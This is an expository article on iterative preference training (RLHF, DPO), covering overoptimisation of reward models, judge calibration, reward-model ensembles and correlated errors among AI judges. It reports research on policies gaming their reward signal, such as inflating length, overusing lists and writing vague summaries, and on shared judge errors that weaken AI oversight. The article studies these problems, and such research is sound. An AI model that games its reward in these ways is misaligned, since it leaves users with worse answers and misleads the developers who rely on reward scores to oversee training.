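# Reward-Model Ensembles and Self-Judging in Iterative Preference Optimisation: How Errors Arise and Compound Across Rounds

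## Preference training in rounds, and how its rewards can go wrong

Preference training adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. Developers show the model pairs of answers to the same question, with the better one marked, and change its parameters to make answers like that one more probable. The method suits summaries, advice, explanations and other work where people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. In its best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer.

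Developers often repeat the procedure in rounds, which papers also call iterations. In each round, the improved model writes new answers, the answers are scored, and training continues on the results. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Repetition keeps the comparisons up to date with what the policy now writes, but a scoring mistake in one round also affects the model that writes the answers for the next.

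### One prompt, two responses

If the policy is given the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" twice, it usually gives two different responses, because it samples its text from a probability distribution. Suppose response A explains in two sentences that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go round the Earth. Response B is longer and better organised, but wrongly says that the Moon does not turn at all.

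A judge, meaning any model that scores or compares responses, now rates both. Suppose its training has led it to score long, neatly structured responses highly, so it gives B 1.5 and A 0.5. The two form a preference pair, with B chosen and A rejected, and training makes B more probable and A less. In round two, the policy more often answers the same prompt the way B did. If both of its new samples contain the mistake, comparing them cannot remove it.

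In practice, training loops usually draw more than two samples per prompt. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a recipe for training in rounds, ranks the samples with a reward model (a model trained to score responses as a stand-in for human preference) and pairs the best with the worst. The experiments in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) do the same with eight samples per prompt. Pairing the extremes gives a clearer contrast, but the top scorer of eight is more likely than a random sample to be one that the reward model overrates.

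### From scores to a training signal

The scores need a meaning, and the usual one comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a single number for each response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The judge's difference of 1.0 in favour of B gives a 73% chance that a person would prefer B. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of zero would give 50%. Developers fit a reward model by adjusting it until this formula gives high probability to the choices in a set of labelled comparisons.

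In classical RLHF the policy then trains to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in the first round is the model that training started from. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

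The policy $\pi$ writes responses $y$, and the formula averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference (the starting model). The result is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge, but it is not a true distance because swapping the models can change it. The unit is the nat. At 1 nat, the policy's own responses are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

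Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

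$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences between rewards matter. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

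$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the chosen response ("winner"), $y_l$ is the rejected one ("loser"), and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. The implicit reward, $\beta \log \rho(y)$, is the score implied by how much more or less probable the policy makes a response than the reference does. The bracket after $\sigma$ is the implicit margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

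In the Moon example with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy equals the reference before training, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on the pair is 0.69. Suppose training makes B 7.4 times as probable as before and A one-twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards become 0.2 and −0.3, the implicit margin is 0.5, and the loss improves to 0.47.

DPO's gradient makes wrong labels a little more harmful. It weights each pair by $\sigma$ of the negative implicit margin, so the weight is largest where the policy ranks the two responses against the label. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important for stable training, and with correct labels it focuses training on the pairs the policy ranks wrongly. But when the judge mislabels a pair, the weight is largest where the policy already had the order right.

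The implicit margin is different from the score gap, which is the judge's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) calls them the "implicit" and "explicit" reward margins. For the Moon pair, the score gap is fixed at 1.0 once the judge rates the responses, while the implicit margin starts at zero and changes as the policy trains. The standard DPO loss contains only the implicit margin, so a pair with a score gap of 0.01 starts training with the same weight as a pair with a gap of 5.

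### Who supplies the labels

This algebra is the same wherever the labels come from, but what happens to a mistake in later rounds depends on their source. Four labelling arrangements are common.

People can label new responses in every round. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human comparisons. People make mistakes too, but retraining the policy does not change how they judge.

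A frozen reward model takes far fewer resources because developers train it once, before the loop starts, and use it to score every round, as in the eight-sample experiments above. Any fault it has in round one is still there in round four, when the policy may be writing responses quite unlike the ones the reward model learned from.

Retraining the reward model each round lets it keep up with the changing policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a loop in which each round begins with the latest policy generating new pairs of responses. A source of true preferences labels the pairs, and a new reward model learns from the labels before the policy trains. This requires a new batch of trustworthy labels every round.

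Under self-judging, the policy or a recent copy of it rates its own responses. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound, has the policy compare each of its candidate answers with the others and uses the average verdict as a reward. It keeps a separate reward for a correct final answer, which is an external check, meaning a measure of correctness that neither the policy nor its judge can influence. Some of the largest models also use self-judging. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that the policy of DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own reward model, using written criteria, and that Kimi K2 trained with a reward from self-critique. The labels cost almost nothing, but a model whose parameters encode the mistaken account of the Moon will tend both to write B and to rate it highly, and each round of training changes the judge along with the writer.

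Wherever models do the scoring, developers can also combine several of them into an ensemble.

### Overoptimisation

A reward model can be right about most responses and still make a policy worse if the policy trains on it for long enough. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation as a pattern in which the score used for training nearly always rises, while true quality rises only for a while and then often falls.

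*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurement, made with models of the GPT-3 family, many generations behind those of 2026. The researchers could not afford enough human judgements to follow true quality through a long training run, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

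They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks its favourite; no parameters change, and the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. In reinforcement learning the policy itself changes, step after step. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ for the distance from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

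$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the DPO loss. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ is the rate at which that gain decays. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict the result at $n = 60{,}000$.

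Larger proxies and more comparisons postponed the decline, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers thought this might depend on their settings. They also linked the two constants to two kinds of error. Selecting by score partly favours responses whose scores were raised by noise, which lowers $\alpha$. And as the policy moves away from the responses that the proxy learned from, the proxy's scores track quality less closely. $\beta$ mostly measures this second error, which turns a slowing gain into a loss.

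The same shape appears with newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold reward of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, to study how far a given amount of data allows a policy to move. It proved, for a simplified setting in which true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. This form fitted the experiments with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats. This limits training in rounds with a frozen reward model, because $M$ stays fixed while the policy can move further in every round.

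DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which differ from it in the shape of the loss. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Under all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and where the penalty was weak it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve of 2022 fitted these results well. The implicit reward was not a useful warning of the decline, because under DPO and SLiC its accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with the quality of the policy's summaries.

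Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, confirmed the pattern on the newer Llama-3.2-3B, this time with a gold reward. Under a weak penalty, DPO and most of the proposed fixes for it peaked after 30% to 40% of the data. They attribute this to the DPO loss restraining the policy only on responses in the data set. As the policy moves away from the model that generated those responses, training can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response and raise that of unlabelled ones. Fresh samples in each round should help, provided their labels are correct.

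### Calibration

A judge's mistakes do less harm when its scores show how unsure it was. Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs and gives 80% confidence for every verdict. If about 80 verdicts are right, it is well calibrated. If 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Confidence usually varies from pair to pair, so researchers summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it. Suppose a judge is 90% confident on 60 pairs and right on 45 of them (75%), and 60% confident on the other 40 pairs and right on 24 of them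 (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. A low ECE doesn't prove that a judge is skilled, because one that tosses a coin and always reports 50% confidence has an ECE of about zero.

Language models that act as judges tend to be overconfident, as *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents. Most tests of this use fixed sets of questions, but Agnihotri and Kapoor measured it on 25,600 responses that a policy wrote during its own training in mathematics. A judge that expressed its confidence through its next-word probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.141, compared with 0.074 for their own company's judge, which was built on the same underlying model. Overconfidence was worst on problems that the policy mostly failed, where even the better judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17% of the time.

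Good calibration doesn't improve plain DPO, because the loss uses only the order of the two responses. A verdict at 51% confidence produces the same preference pair as one at 99%. Confidence matters when a method uses it to weight pairs or exclude doubtful ones.

### From round one to round four

Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the effect of training in rounds. Suppose people supply fresh labels and developers train a new reward model $k$ times, with the policy covering a distance of $d/k$ each time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances add up, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than after a single run of distance $d$. For four rounds, the gain is about $1.39\,\beta d$. On this account, the gain comes entirely from repairing the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses, while the loss to scoring noise, which is part of $\alpha$, does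 not change.

The results differ when the labels are bad. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In each round, a larger reward model scored the policy's new responses, and the researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, judged by GPT-4.1-nano, that the policy won against the model from before preference training.

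| Share of labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean labels, every round helped. With one label in ten wrong, the first two rounds still seemed to go well, but the third lost part of the gain. The bottom row is less surprising because most of its labels are wrong. Fu and Xue attribute the problem to the reference model. In their loop, as in many others, each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, so the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that has already learned the earlier mistakes. When they replaced that reference with a weighted blend of all the policies so far, the third-round result with 10% wrong labels rose to 68.4.

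This result comes from one small model, and decline is not inevitable. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports steady improvement over two successive rounds of DPO on samples selected by a reward model, with no sign of the policy exploiting the score. Random swaps are also less harmful than a real judge's errors in one respect, because they fall on different pairs each time and favour no particular kind of response, whereas a judge that overrates long, tidy answers will do so in every round.

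An error made in round one can shrink, persist or grow by round four. The mistake about the Moon shrinks if a later label ranks an answer like A above one like B while the policy still writes both. It persists if the judge keeps making the same mistake, or if the policy has stopped writing A and leaves nothing to compare. It grows if training on B also makes the judge favour B more, or spreads the same fault to prompts the judge had scored correctly before.

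## Ensembles of reward models: which errors averaging removes

Developers can train several reward models instead of one and average their scores. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose three reward models score the two Moon responses. If only one overrates long, tidy text, the other two pull B's average down, and the correct response, A, may win. If all three overrate such text, B's average is as inflated as the separate scores, and the ensemble mislabels the pair just as a single judge would.

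### Five reward models, combined in three ways

In 2023, four researchers at Cambridge and University College London ran the first experiments on whether ensembles prevent overoptimisation in language models. Their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, uses Gao and colleagues' gold-reward design with public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, the researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels swapped at random.

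Each ensemble had five proxies. All five started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers compared three rules for combining the $k$ scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

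The third rule subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from their mean, so it marks down responses on which the members disagree. Suppose one member wrongly gives a poor response a score of 3 and the other four give it 1. The mean is 1.4, the worst-case score is 1, and the penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1.08. If all five members wrongly give it 3, every rule returns 3.

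The best-of-n tests went up to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With clean labels, all three rules ended with gold scores about 30% above the average for a single reward model of the same size (44 million parameters). With noisy labels, the advantage rose to 70–75%. The worst-case and penalised rules showed no overoptimisation in either condition, but the plain mean did with noisy labels.

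Reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and penalised rules reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient twenty times as large, which also limited the policy's real improvement.

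The plain mean ignores how much the members disagree. When the policy trained on the mean of reward models trained on noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times, because the policy was moving towards responses that only some of them overrated. Under the penalised rule, the variance grew by about 20%. Picking one good reward model in advance would have been hard, because the member that did worst on held-out comparisons was not overoptimised in best-of-n sampling, while some that did better on them were.

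### Different seeds before and after pretraining

Sharing one pretrained model might limit how much the members of an ensemble can differ. To test this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five copies differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial parameters and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then trained each copy into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task. From these they could build a pretrain ensemble, whose five members come from different pretrained copies, or a fine-tune ensemble, whose five members come from the same copy. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

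The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on selected responses. Given 16 responses to one prompt, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses highest more than half the time on the first two tasks.

Ensemble diversity helped modestly in best-of-n sampling. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% with a pretrain ensemble. The differences were larger in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The table shows results for assistant policies trained against reward models of 220 million parameters, where the ensembles averaged their members' scores. Each figure is the policy's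 average score from a larger, separate reward model. A lower KL penalty lets the policy move further from the starting policy.

| Trained against | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three eventually declined in quality, but the pretrain ensemble declined later and much less. With larger reward models, policies trained against pretrain ensembles showed no such decline. However, the separate reward model had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensemble members, so it could not expose any errors it shared with them. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2 as the judge, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more overoptimisation.

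Policies trained for helpfulness produced lists in roughly half of their answers, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote short news summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the article. In each case the members of the pretrain ensemble largely favoured the same habit, and so did the ensemble's mean.

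### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

The two 2023 papers differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. In both, ensembles beat single reward models, but reinforcement learning still overoptimised an ensemble when the KL penalty was too weak. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* concludes that its conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it.

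Much of the difference probably comes from the labels. In the first paper, the gold model supplied the labels and scored the results, so the only errors in the labels were random swaps. Members with different seeds are likely to fit these swaps differently, producing disagreement that a conservative rule can penalise. Human comparisons contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every member trained on them learns the same bias.

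The lists need another explanation, since they were equally common among the preferred and rejected responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushes the policy far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. Ensemble members usually disagree much less about unfamiliar cases than about borderline ones.

The training runs also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. The earlier experiments tracked scores within runs of fixed length, and a policy partway through such a run may not yet have learned to exploit the errors available at that distance.

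The choice of rule mattered less in the Google experiments, where the plain mean was usually at or near the top. Conservative rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries, which fits the idea that they help when scores are noisy. These rules also need extra care because the Bradley–Terry formula determines only differences between rewards, so each member's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant. If one member's constant is very low, the worst-case rule uses only that member's score for every response. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each reward model to keep the sum of its two scores for a pair close to zero.

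### Averaging parameters instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation to score a response as a single model. WARM (weight-averaged reward models), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the extra computation by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one model. The members have to share their pretraining, because averaging networks trained separately from scratch rarely gives a working network. WARM therefore lacks the kind of diversity that helped most in the Google experiments.

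Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared WARM with ensembles under the three rules in PPO training on the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. They also tested their own method, which makes eight copies of some layers, trains the copies to specialise and merges them into one reward model. With four or six of the specialised copies active during training, it generally kept higher gold scores than WARM and the ensembles, though its gold scores still fell after peaking. The reward models were weak, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for better ones. On one set of helpfulness comparisons, the single reward model agreed with the human choice 44.6% of the time and the mean of the ensemble 55.0%.

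### How much averaging can remove

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much error remains after averaging. Suppose $J$ judges score a response on a common scale, and judge $j$'s score is the true quality plus an error $e_j$. Across the responses a policy might write to a prompt, each error averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. (These symbols are unrelated to the logistic function and the probability ratio in the DPO loss.) The error of the mean score is $\bar e = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j$. Its variance contains $J$ terms equal to $\sigma^2$, one for each judge, and $J(J-1)$ covariance terms that average $\rho\sigma^2$, one for each ordered pair of judges:

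$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\,\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the number of judges grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$, which adding judges cannot remove. If the errors are independent, $\rho = 0$ and averaging four judges cuts the variance to a quarter. If the judges all make identical errors, $\rho = 1$ and averaging does not reduce the variance.

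The same result can be expressed as an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

If $n$ judges' errors have equal variance and pairwise correlation $\rho$, averaging their scores reduces error variance as much as averaging $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent judges. At $\rho = 0.5$, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. Adding more judges raises this number towards a limit of $1/\rho$, which here is two. The formula comes from survey statistics, where it describes how little a pollster gains by interviewing more members of the same household.

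### What disagreement cannot reveal

Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a warning that a score is unreliable. Afrin and Shihab define disagreement as the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, the same variance that the penalised rule subtracts. If the judges have no separate biases on the prompt, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

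Adding this to the variance of the averaged error gives exactly $\sigma^2$. Each judge's error variance therefore splits into a part that appears as disagreement between the judges and a part that remains after averaging. For a given $\sigma$, a higher correlation between the judges' errors makes the ensemble less accurate and makes the judges agree more.

The error that all the judges share cannot be recovered from their scores alone. Suppose four judges give the long, mistaken Moon response 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. Its true quality could be 1.5, with the judges right on average, or −0.5, with each judge overrating it by about 2. The scores and the disagreement between them are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, for any function $h$ of the response that averages zero, adding $h$ to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the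 scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires an external check or an assumption about how the errors arise.

The check must be accurate. If the judges' errors are measured against an outside judge whose own scores contain independent noise, that noise enters every judge's measured error and looks exactly like an error they share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges with independent errors would solve this problem. When they tried two reward models from different families as the outside judges, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers most need a substitute for an exact answer.

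Disagreement might still help developers choose which prompts to train on. In a pilot experiment, Afrin and Shihab ran three rounds of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using the ensemble's mean score to label the pairs. One version trained on the prompts with the most disagreement, and the other on randomly chosen prompts. Across three pairs of runs, a separate judge scored the first version 0.023 higher on average (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069), which is too uncertain to show a benefit or rule one out.

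### What a search for the highest score can exploit

Variance describes the error on a typical response, but training favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose a policy writes $K$ responses and the ensemble picks its favourite. Let $v$ be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ errors $z_1, \dots, z_K$. For any positive number $t$,

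$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right] \le \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t z_k}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{t v}{2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all the exponentials, and the second uses the assumption about large errors. Choosing $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$ minimises the right-hand side and gives the bound $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. On average, the ensemble overrates its chosen response by at most this much, apart from any constant bias on the prompt.

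Take $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$ and the best of 32 responses:

| Judges | Variance left in the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number | Bound on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 | 2.08 |
| Infinitely many | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.86 |

Adding three judges lowers the bound by about a fifth, and adding any number beyond that lowers it by at most another tenth. Sampling more responses can cancel these gains. With four judges, the bound returns to 2.63 when the policy writes 256 responses instead of 32, and with infinitely many judges it does so at 1,024. If the judges' errors were independent, four judges would lower the bound for 32 responses to 1.32, and adding more would keep lowering it.

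Choosing the response the ensemble scores highest, rather than the truly best one, lowers quality on average by at most twice the bound on the largest error. The actual loss can be much smaller: in simulations with normally distributed errors, it never exceeded 12% of this limit, while the largest error reached 79% of its bound.

### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab estimated the effective number for real judges using five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. In an audit in their archive, a panel of four with members from all three families had an effective number of 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on those from another. When judges chose the best of 32 responses, using these four instead of one cut the overrating of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The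 quality lost to wrong choices fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The outside judge was a single reward model built on Llama. Its independent noise would make the four judges look more alike than they are, while any errors it shared with them would make them look less alike.

A second audit used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so quality could be measured without a learned judge. A 360-million-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 problems, and the researchers tested all 31 possible panels of the five judges. On the 120 held-out test problems, the five-judge mean chose a correct solution 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also clearly reduced the inflation of the chosen solution's score. But about 37% of the test problems had at least one correct solution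 among the 32, so the ensemble chose a wrong solution for most of the problems where a correct one was available.

No other rule clearly beat the plain mean. The worst-case rule, the disagreement penalty and weights based on the measured correlations each scored 10.8%, one more correct answer out of 120 than the mean. CARE, a method designed to model shared errors, scored 9.2%, and the judge that had looked best beforehand scored 7.5%.

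These results cover one task and a very weak generator, a 360-million-parameter model that solved only about 3% of the problems. Correct answers were therefore rare regardless of the judges. Afrin and Shihab also derived a procedure for certifying an ensemble's error from data, but with their 80 pairs of solutions it gave no useful guarantee in any setting. They estimate it would need about 100,000 pairs.

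### Judges from different companies

The reward models in these experiments were small and often closely related. Recent measurements give little evidence that judges from competing companies, with different training data and designs, make mistakes that are more independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with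 accuracy, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected by chance given how accurate the two models are.

A judge that shares a model's errors can overrate its answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark free-text answers from 39 models, and all nine favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A judge from another company may still share a model's mistakes, and the overlap is greatest when a model judges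 itself.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of shared errors in judging panels. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of votes is therefore $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$, and it could not exceed about 2.6 for a panel of any size with the same average correlation.

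The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, almost the same as its best member's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Items that are hard for everyone account for only a small part of this shortfall. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation between them to 0.456.

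Using judges from different model families barely reduced the correlation between them. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and only about 0.05 higher within a family, and the three most correlated pairs all paired judges from different companies. Training loops that rely on a three-family judge ensemble to keep errors independent may therefore get less benefit than expected. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use some of the correct labels.

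Most of these measurements come from questions with fixed answers, whereas a reward model usually scores free text. Kohli also repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with a known better answer, and found an effective number of 1.99. The panel chose correctly on 92.7% of the pairs and its best member on 95.5%. But a developer needs labelled data to know which member is best, and earlier work found that panels usually outperform the average judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable protection against picking a bad judge, but not against faults that all the judges share.

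### When the policy adapts to the ensemble

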